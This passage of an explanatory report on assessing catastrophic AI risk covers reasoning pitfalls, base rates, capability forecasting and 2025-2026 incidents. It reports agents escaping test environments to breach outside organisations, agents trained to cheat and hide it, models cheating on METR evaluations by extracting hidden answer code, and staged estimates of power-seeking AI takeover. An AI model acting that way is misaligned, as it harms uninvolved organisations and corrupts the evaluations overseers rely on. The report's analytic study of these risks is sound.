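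The better model can still lead to more severe outages even if it doesn't make the third step easier. Suppose it doubles the number of groups that reach a utility's control systems, and the same proportion of them go on to cause a severe outage. The number of severe outages then doubles too. The judgment that AI gives little help with the third step also needs checking when a new model appears, because a model that could break in again after each repair would make that step easier.

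### Arguing from what could happen

A pathway can have clear steps and still rest only on what could happen. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, uses the term "mere possibility argument" for the reasoning that nobody should take an action because it can lead to a bad outcome. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) discusses nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules.

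Hansson thinks such arguments are sometimes right. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, it is reasonable to tell him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think so. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action might cause a quarrel that ends in a war, but so might doing nothing, so the possibility doesn't help anyone choose. He proposes two tests to sort the relevant arguments from the rest.

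In the test of alternative effects, Hansson looks for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. Critics of nanotechnology feared that states would use insect-sized flying robots as weapons. Hansson replies that states could also use them to gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. In the test of alternative causes, he asks whether the same outcome is just as plausible without the technology. He doubts that a "nano divide" between rich and poor is an argument against nanotechnology in particular, because any useful new technology might divide people in the same way.

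Suppose someone argues that a company should not release a model because it can find flaws in software, which criminals could exploit to cause a blackout. Power utilities could use the same model to find and fix those flaws. If nobody has a reason to think that attackers would benefit more than defenders, the argument fails the first test. Hansson notes that when the two possibilities matter equally, the second only cancels the original argument. It doesn't show that the company should release the model.

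Someone could rescue the argument by being more specific. Perhaps small utilities take months to install a fix because they can't easily switch off the equipment, so attackers who get the model on the same day as the utilities have a head start. Evidence about how quickly utilities install fixes could support or refute this. The more specific argument would also suggest giving utilities access first, rather than withholding the model altogether.

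The second test is whether criminals could do the same thing without this model. If they could do it as easily with older tools or a rival's model, the outage is no reason to withhold this one. This test is close to asking about uplift, and it is weak when several companies compete, because each can point to the others' models and conclude that its own release changes nothing. A company that relies on this argument should name the alternative, say who can get it, and check that it gives the same help.

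Both tests are for cases where nobody can say how probable the outcomes are. An assessor who has evidence about probability should use it. For example, if attackers have benefited from similar tools far more often than defenders, it isn't enough to reply that defenders could benefit too.

### When "if" becomes "now that"

In the same debate about nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how writers on ethics used imagined futures. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the physicist's blog Soft Machines, summarises the objection. A writer begins by saying that if engineers learn to build things molecule by molecule, there will be abundance everywhere, and then concludes that people should start adjusting their economies. The writer has dropped the "if", and readers are preparing for the technology as though it were on its way.

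Nordmann also thought that ethical attention was scarce and that futuristic scenarios wasted it. Grunwald quotes a later paper in which Nordmann and Arie Rip complain that nanoethics dwelt on thought-reading devices and neglected ordinary developments that mattered more.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, replied that banning scenarios that seem too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. If people may discuss a technology's dangers only once it works, scientists and investors will have made most of the choices before the discussion starts.

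The two positions can be combined because Nordmann's point about "if" and "then" is about how people draw conclusions. An assessor can study an unlikely scenario and still respect that point, provided that the condition stays attached to the recommendation. "Utilities must prepare for continuous attacks by AI" leaves the condition out. A capability threshold is a promise that includes it, such as "If a model can complete an intrusion without human help, its developer will restrict access," and testers can find out whether the condition holds.

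The complaint about wasted attention is harder to dismiss, because time spent on an unexplained collapse of every power grid can't be spent on the utility attack. But the case for waiting is weaker for AI than it was for nanotechnology, where the imagined devices were decades away if they were possible at all. An assessor who had refused to consider break-ins by AI agents until the Hugging Face breach would have had no time to prepare for them.

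### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Once the assessor has written out the steps, the pathway reads like a story, and people tend to overestimate how likely detailed stories are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average answer was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

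The answers can't both be right. Any invasion followed by a break in relations includes a break in relations, so the longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which presumably made the break easier to imagine. Critics have argued that people in similar experiments misread the question, taking the shorter option to rule out the added detail. That explanation fits the forecasters less well, since each saw only one description.

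The same thing can happen with the utility attack. If the assessor adds that the criminals get in through a contractor and strike during a heatwave, the attack becomes easier to picture. But that version excludes attacks in winter and attacks by any other route, so it is less probable than an attack in general. The assessor still needs details to test the steps. One precaution is to estimate the probability of the harm in its plainest form first, then check that no detailed version gets a higher number.

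### Why multiplying steps can give too small an answer

Another precaution is to estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the results. Each step that might fail lowers the total, which keeps a vivid story from seeming likely, but the total can also end up far too low.

The probability that every step in a pathway happens is the probability of the first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that a pathway has six steps, and an assessor who is unsure about all of them gives each a probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the total is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If success at the earlier steps raises the probability of each later one to 0.8, the total is 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 16%, which is about ten times as high even though the first step still has a probability of 0.5.

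Success at one step often makes the next more likely. A group that has got into a utility's network is probably more skilled than average, or the utility's defences are probably weaker than average. Either would help the group reach the control systems. An assessor who assumes an average group and an average utility at every step ignores this information.

Nate Silver, a statistician who forecasts elections, made an estimate of this kind in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But once Trump had survived the first few stages, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so even odds were too low for the remaining ones.

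Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thought people make the error worse by hesitating to call any stage nearly certain and by overlooking routes to the outcome that skip a stage. One such route is the branch in which a utility's own staff shut off the service.

The best-known staged estimate in AI safety is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he estimated the chance that AI systems would take control from humanity by 2070.

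| Stage | Probability, if all earlier stages happen |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
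| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage. | 65% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith made each figure conditional on the earlier stages, so he avoided the simplest form of the error. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of disaster from superintelligent AI, thought Carlsmith's figures were still far too low. He considered several stages close to certain and put the total above 75%. The philosopher David Thorstad, who thought Carlsmith had given too little reason to expect AI systems to seek power, put the total below one in a million.

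Small changes to a few stages can change the total a lot. If both of the 40% figures rise to 60%, the total goes from 5% to nearly 12%. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The 5% was therefore a rough estimate. The stages are more useful for locating a disagreement, because a critic has to say which figure is wrong and why. They work less well when people disagree about something that affects several stages at once. Someone who expects AI systems to seek power by default will raise the third, fourth and fifth figures together, so one disagreement changes the total three times over.

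An assessor can guard against both errors by estimating how likely the whole pathway is, both directly and step by step. If the direct estimate is much higher, either a persuasive story has inflated it or the steps leave something out, and the assessor has to work out which.

### The pathways nobody wrote down

Even if an assessor tests every step carefully, the dangerous pathway may be one that nobody has thought of. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, makes this objection to five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. It argues that any list of scenarios is incomplete, and that the companies treat whatever is missing as safe enough to ignore. In its March 2025 policy, for example, Anthropic said it would make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. In the same policy, it left highly persuasive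 AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk, including the risk from unknown pathways, and to stop if it is too high. They are right that testing the pathways on a list doesn't measure the risk from those missing from it. Wisakanto and colleagues also say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, which is why they sample widely. But it is much less clear how anyone would calculate the risk from unknown pathways, since nobody can estimate steps they haven't identified.

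The oil industry may offer a rough guide. According to Collman and colleagues, oil companies distinguish documented risks from ones they did not expect, and when they investigate accidents and near misses, they try to move risks from the second group to the first. An AI developer could count how many of its incidents fell outside every pathway it had written beforehand. If half of them did, its list is probably missing many pathways. The count would come mostly from minor incidents, though, and catastrophes may not follow the same pattern.

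Past experience can mislead assessors about which scenarios to add. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem" and proposes that analysts systematically generate catastrophic scenarios, then refine them. Outsiders can also suggest scenarios. For example, an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional terrorist attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Terrorists have killed more than 50 people with ordinary explosives, so the harm can be large enough for California's definition. An assessor would still have to test whether a model would add much to what terrorists can already learn.

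A pre-mortem is another way to find missing pathways. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for business projects. Before starting a project, the team imagines that the project has failed, and each member writes down why. People who would hesitate to criticise a plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone has agreed to assume.

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack carried out with AI, using the same threshold of harm as California's law. Stephen Casper, a co-author, described it in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* in the Harvard Gazette. He expects the attackers would use either a poorly safeguarded model on a company's own servers or an open-weight model. He says open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about six months, and that removing their safeguards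 or strengthening their harmful abilities would cost a few thousand dollars at most.

This raises the question of where the criminals get their model, which the three steps of the utility case leave out. A developer with strong monitoring might reasonably conclude that the group would use another developer's model, but a developer that publishes its weights couldn't see what the group was doing or cut it off.

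The pre-mortem only partly answers MIRI's objection. The researchers began with a terrorist attack, and Casper says the main concerns are biological, chemical and cyber risks, which developers already study. Starting from a known type of harm can reveal new routes to it but is unlikely to reveal a type of harm that nobody has considered. It might help to give a group only the result, such as a region that has been without water for a month, and ask them to explain it without assuming an attack. The group should include people who run water systems and hospitals and had no part in writing the original list.

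## Using a historical record with few or no catastrophes

After writing out a pathway, the assessor can ask how often anything like it has happened. For severe harms, the answer is usually never or almost never. In the invented case, suppose a country has kept records for 50 years and no criminal group has caused a severe outage at a regional utility in that time. The base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in a defined record, is then zero.

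A base rate of zero doesn't mean the chance is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death.

### What 50 quiet years imply

Statisticians have several ways to estimate risk from a record with no events. The simplest is the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. If each year counts as a trial, 50 years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 3/50, or 6% a year. If the true chance were 6% a year, a run of 50 quiet years would occur only about one time in twenty, so higher figures are hard to reconcile with the record. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, get the same 6% for a hospital that has treated 50 sepsis patients without a preventable death. They add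 that decision-makers also want to know the most likely level of risk, which would be much closer to zero.

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives an estimate instead of a limit. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without, and takes the proportion of years with an attack. That makes 1/52, or 1.9%. Adding these years amounts to assuming, before looking at the record, that every yearly chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

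Another common starting point is the Jeffreys prior. A prior is a set of beliefs held before seeing the data, and this one gives more weight to chances near 0 or 100%. Using it is equivalent to adding one imaginary year to the record, half with a catastrophe and half without one, so the estimate is 0.5/51, or 1.0%.

| Method | Calculation | Yearly chance | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3 ÷ 50 | 6% | Upper limit |
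| Laplace's rule | (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) | 1.9% | Estimate, if all chances were equally likely at the start |
| Jeffreys prior | (0 + 0.5) ÷ (50 + 1) | 1.0% | Estimate, if very low and very high chances were likelier at the start |
| Quigley and colleagues' formula | 2 ÷ (5 × 50) | 0.8% | Estimate meant to keep the largest expected error small |

In the invented case, the yearly chance of a severe attack without AI is 2%, which is Laplace's figure rounded. An assessor could defend 1% equally well.

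The choice of prior, or starting assumption, matters most when the record is short. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) report in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that after only ten trials with no events, the upper limit on the risk can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which supposedly neutral prior the statistician picks. They recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. In their main example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors would expect the new one to be roughly similar. When Winkler and colleagues start from that rate and allow for the new agent being several times worse, the limit falls to 0.11%.

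They also show that a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the doctors had used the rule of three's upper limit for the false-alarm rate, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. With the best estimate, it was 5.3%.

The same thing can happen with the utility attack. Suppose AI raises the yearly rate to 12%. If the assessor has cautiously set the baseline at the upper limit of 6%, the rate has only doubled. If the baseline is 2%, the rate has risen sixfold, and the model looks much more dangerous.

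### How little a short quiet spell shows

Capable models have been available for several years without a catastrophe, which is some evidence of safety, but not much. Suppose AI has raised the rate of severe attacks on utilities from 0.02 a year to 0.12 (both figures are invented). If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × years). Over five years, that chance is e^(−0.1), or 90%, at the old rate and e^(−0.6), or 55%, at the new one. Five years without an attack would therefore be more likely than not even if the rate had risen sixfold.

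An assessor who began with even odds on the two rates would still put the chance of the higher one at 38% after five years without an attack. At least one attack in those five years would instead raise that chance from 50% to 83%. An attack-free period would have to last 25 years before its probability at the higher rate fell to 5%.

The 50-year record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because conditions changed during that period. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter that draws on documents from American federal agencies, Hammer notes that thirty years ago a person had to enter a water plant to change its chemical dosing. Operators and suppliers now log in remotely. If only the last 30 years are relevant to remote attacks, Laplace's rule gives 3.1% and the rule of three gives 10%.

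There are also more attackers. Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian newspaper's summary of a Financial Times analysis, reports figures from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The company tracked about 1,500 cyber-extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. It found about 7,500 more incidents in the first nine months of 2026. The increase began before AI tools were widespread, so attributing all of it to AI would overstate the models' effect.

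### Choosing what to count

Every base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past events that the assessor treats as comparable. The record of American utilities supports at least two reference classes.

A narrow reference class contains only cyberattacks that blacked out the grid or delivered contaminated water. Hammer finds none in the United States, so applying Laplace's rule to 30 years of connected equipment would again give about a 3% chance of such an attack each year.

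A wider class includes attacks in which intruders tampered with the equipment that runs a water system. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff ran the station by hand. Two months later, intruders made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. In August 2026, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*. That is three campaigns in about three years, or about one a year, and others probably went unreported.

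The narrow class matches the harm in question but contains no events. The wider class contains three campaigns, none of them severe, and investigators linked all three to hackers associated with Iran or Russia, whose goals may differ from those of criminals seeking a ransom. To apply the wider class to the utility case, the assessor has to estimate what fraction of such attacks would become severe. At one attack a year, a 2% baseline means that one in 50 does, and three attacks without a disaster are too few to test that estimate.

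Which events count also depends on geography. If the narrow class covered the whole world, it would include the December 2015 attack in which hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

Deciding what counts as one event can matter just as much. American agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the type used at Aliquippa, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. These 34 were not independent trials, because one group exploited the same weakness in all of them. It is best to choose the classes before calculating anything and then report both results, because an assessor who sees the rates first can pick whichever suits the company.

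### What Aum Shinrikyo shows that a count hides

A count of attacks doesn't show why attempts failed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier spent years trying to develop biological weapons. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes biological attacks in 1990 that nobody noticed and another in 1993 that caused no human injuries. A list of attacks ranked by deaths would omit all of these attempts.

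Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, points out that the cult's effort was one of only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. The other was the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Neither caused mass casualties. From this record, Laplace's rule would give a 25% chance of mass casualties per attempt, and the Jeffreys prior would give 17%. These figures come almost entirely from the starting assumptions, so the details of the attempts are more useful than the count.

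Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied those details for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they interviewed key members of the cult, including some in prison and on death row.

Aum Shinrikyo lacked practical skill more than money. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation, but still failed to make a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, at the launch of the CNAS study, said biological work requires "a hands-on feel", whereas people with suitable training could get further with chemical weapons by following instructions. Danzig and colleagues also found that the cult's strict hierarchy made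 the weapons programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and judged them.

This history suggests that an assessor should look for a model's ability to notice and correct a novice's mistakes. If the cult mainly lacked practical skill, that ability would have helped it more than good answers to written questions. Failed attempts are only partly reassuring, because a group that fails may try again. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult.

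Aum Shinrikyo is a single, unusual case, and a group that recruited an experienced specialist might not have met the same obstacle. But the approach also works for the utility attack, where there are more cases to examine. In February 2020, for example, ransomware (software that locks up data until the victim pays) spread from an American gas company's office network into its control network. It locked the screens that operators watched but did not affect the controllers, and the company never lost control of its equipment. A count of disasters would leave this case out, even though the criminals got most of the way through the second step of the pathway.

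### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers succeeded against only a few of the targets, and Claude's output sometimes listed passwords that did not work.

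Another attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* reports that the attack compromised some 400 million records, citing the security company Check Point. The campaign also reached a water utility, according to Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment. HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも* reports that the intruders got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to explore it. Claude found equipment connected to the water controls, behind a login page that required only a password, and identified it as a possible way in. This is the closest real case to the invented attack. The intruders had completed the first step and were looking for a way to take the second.

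In other incidents, no human was directing an attack. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which agents escaped a test environment and reached outside organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Cross also describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes a case, revealed in September, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database while doing research.

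Another case followed on 20 October. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* describes an experiment in which Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave about 40 AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

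The largest act of sabotage reported since then may have had little to do with AI. In October, attackers raised the temperature of freezers in more than 700 French shops, spoiling food and causing fires. TechRadar puts the food losses in the tens of millions of euros, far below the $1 billion in California's law. France blamed Iran, whose officials called the accusation "baseless and biased", according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports that researchers found possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running Claude, but nobody has proved that Claude was used in the attacks.

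Some reported incidents are too poorly verified to count in the record yet. A security consultant said on CNN that AI agents had stolen a company's data and locked its systems within 14 minutes, but nobody has verified his account or named the company, according to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a report that an AI agent had logged in to a system, found a flaw and reached personal data, according to *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026). An assessor can list such reports separately and move them to the main record if investigators confirm them.

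### What the incidents support

The incidents bear out some earlier warnings. In 2016, researchers including Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The Hugging Face breach looks like an extreme example, since METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The espionage campaign and the Mexican attacks support a different prediction, that models would take over much of the skilled work in hacking.

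The incidents described here offer much less support for forecasts of mass death or permanent loss of control. None of them reached the scale of severe harm, and most of the unauthorised agent activity arose in tests. The AI Security Institute's figure of about 8% of runs is not a rate for ordinary use, because it depends on the tasks the researchers set and the access they allowed.

When a record contains no catastrophes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3 divided by the number of cases. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list of 59 public incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. If none of them caused severe harm, the upper limit is 3/59, or about 5% per incident. At the list's pace of roughly 47 incidents a year,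 a 5% rate would mean about two severe incidents annually. The true rate may be far lower, but this record can't establish that.

The list is also incomplete. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so many incidents from autumn 2026 may not be public yet. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether a later model would behave the same way.

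### Poor security or a new kind of danger?

An essay published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 argues that people have read too much into these incidents. Its two writers, who come from environmental policy and say they have no expertise in AI, attribute the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI's choices. In training, agents had been rewarded for cheating when they weren't caught, so they learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The essay says that all the high-profile incidents involved models in training or under test, and compares them to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find its faults. It also argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The writers still consider criminal and military misuse a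 real danger.

Daryl Flack, a partner at the security firm Avella Security, makes a similar point in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, warning against mistaking demonstrations under controlled conditions for evidence that AI is about to operate at scale beyond human control. Hammer finds that every confirmed incident at American utilities began with a weakness such as a shared or default password, which fits the argument about old risks.

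The sceptics are right that the agents broke out because the test environment was badly built, so developers should build better ones. Nobody needs to suppose that the agents had ambitions of their own. But poor security is also common outside laboratories, so an attacker who can only exploit careless utilities would still have many targets. In May 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic cybersecurity requirements.

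The comparison with test flights is also less reassuring than it sounds, because test pilots fly prototypes away from towns, while these tests damaged or exposed the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. Several leading developers made this kind of mistake within a few months, so an assessor shouldn't assume containment will work.

Even if AI risks resemble old ones, a familiar attack can become much more frequent. In the invented case, the rate could rise from 0.02 to 0.12 a year without any new technique if AI enabled six times as many groups to carry out the old one. American agencies saw signs of such help in August 2026, when they warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated tools against the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment (Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). However, Orange Cyberdefense found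 no fully automated, AI-run attack among the extortion cases it analysed.

Both sides accept that people will misuse these tools, but they disagree about whether an agent's behaviour in a badly run test reveals much about its behaviour in ordinary use. For each incident, an assessor can record which safeguards were switched on, who set the task and how far along the pathway the intrusion got. If similar breaches occur in released products with their normal safeguards working, sceptics will no longer be able to attribute them to badly run tests.

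## Forecasting AI capability over the planning period

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show what models could do at the time. A safeguard that a developer starts building today will have to work against later models, which will probably be more capable. An assessor therefore has to decide how far ahead to look, then forecast what models will be able to do by then.

### Setting the planning period

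The planning period is the time until the next assessment plus the time needed to put safeguards in place. If a developer assesses its models every three months and needs six months to tighten its security, its planning period is nine months. Suppose it decides today that its security is good enough. It can change its mind in month three, but any improvements it orders then won't be ready until month nine. If one of its models becomes dangerous in month five, the developer will be unprepared for four months. So the assessor has to ask today whether a model could cross the capability threshold at any time before month nine.

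The length of the planning period depends on the safeguard. A developer might add a filter to a chatbot's answers in weeks, but protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service could take years. A company can shorten the period by assessing more often or by building some safeguards before it needs them. It can also delay a release until the safeguards are ready, which prevents misuse by the public in the meantime, but thieves can steal the model and staff can use it as soon as it exists. For an open-weight model, the period has no clear end because people can keep improving the copies they download.

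Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. The company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as a year earlier, with AI help accounting for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic may have been right in August, but by October it was close to the threshold.

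METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check its reasoning properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to measure it in several generations of models and extend the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It isn't how long the model can work by itself, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

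METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks and times them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR fits h and β to the model's results.

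The horizon averages over tasks of very uneven difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) published new estimates in January based on a larger set of tasks. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. An assessor can use any of these doubling times to forecast. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d days, in m days it will be H × 2^(m/d).

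METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table projects three possible starting values nine months forward. The middle column uses a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023.

| Horizon at the start | After nine months, doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days |
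|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 21 hours | 40 hours | 72 hours |
| 16 hours | 39 hours | 76 hours | 135 hours |
| 55 hours | 134 hours | 262 hours | 464 hours |

Suppose a developer has set a capability threshold at 100 hours (an invented figure). If the true starting value is 16 hours, the model line crosses the threshold within nine months only at the fastest rate. It crosses in that time at every rate if the starting value is 55 hours, and at none if it is 8.5 hours.

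The starting value adds more uncertainty to this forecast than the doubling time does. Starting from 16 hours, the forecast varies by a factor of about 3.5 between the slowest and fastest trends, while the interval for the starting value covers a factor of about 6.5. The developer would therefore learn more from measuring its current model better than from settling the debate over the doubling time.

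### Why the starting value is so uncertain

METR has too few long tasks. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those, and METR used estimates for the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that can do nearly every task in the set would get much the same score whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100.

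In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (November 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

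The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because its estimates for old models went down and those for some recent models went up. The change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the assumed shape of the curve almost guarantees that the line on METR's chart will stay straight whenever a new model solves one more task. If that's right, a smooth trend is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

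Cheating by models makes their capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them all as failures may miss tasks the model could have done without cheating.

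### What the newer figures add

The nine months in the table run from March to December 2026, so it should now be possible to check the forecast. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities have kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. But models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

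Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, roughly estimated that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That would be near the slowest of the three forecasts that start from 16 hours. He based the estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index instead of testing models on tasks that long, so it is only a loose check.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks such estimates are badly misleading about real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks and a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, which is seldom true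 of a researcher's requests. Naam adds that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had predicted.

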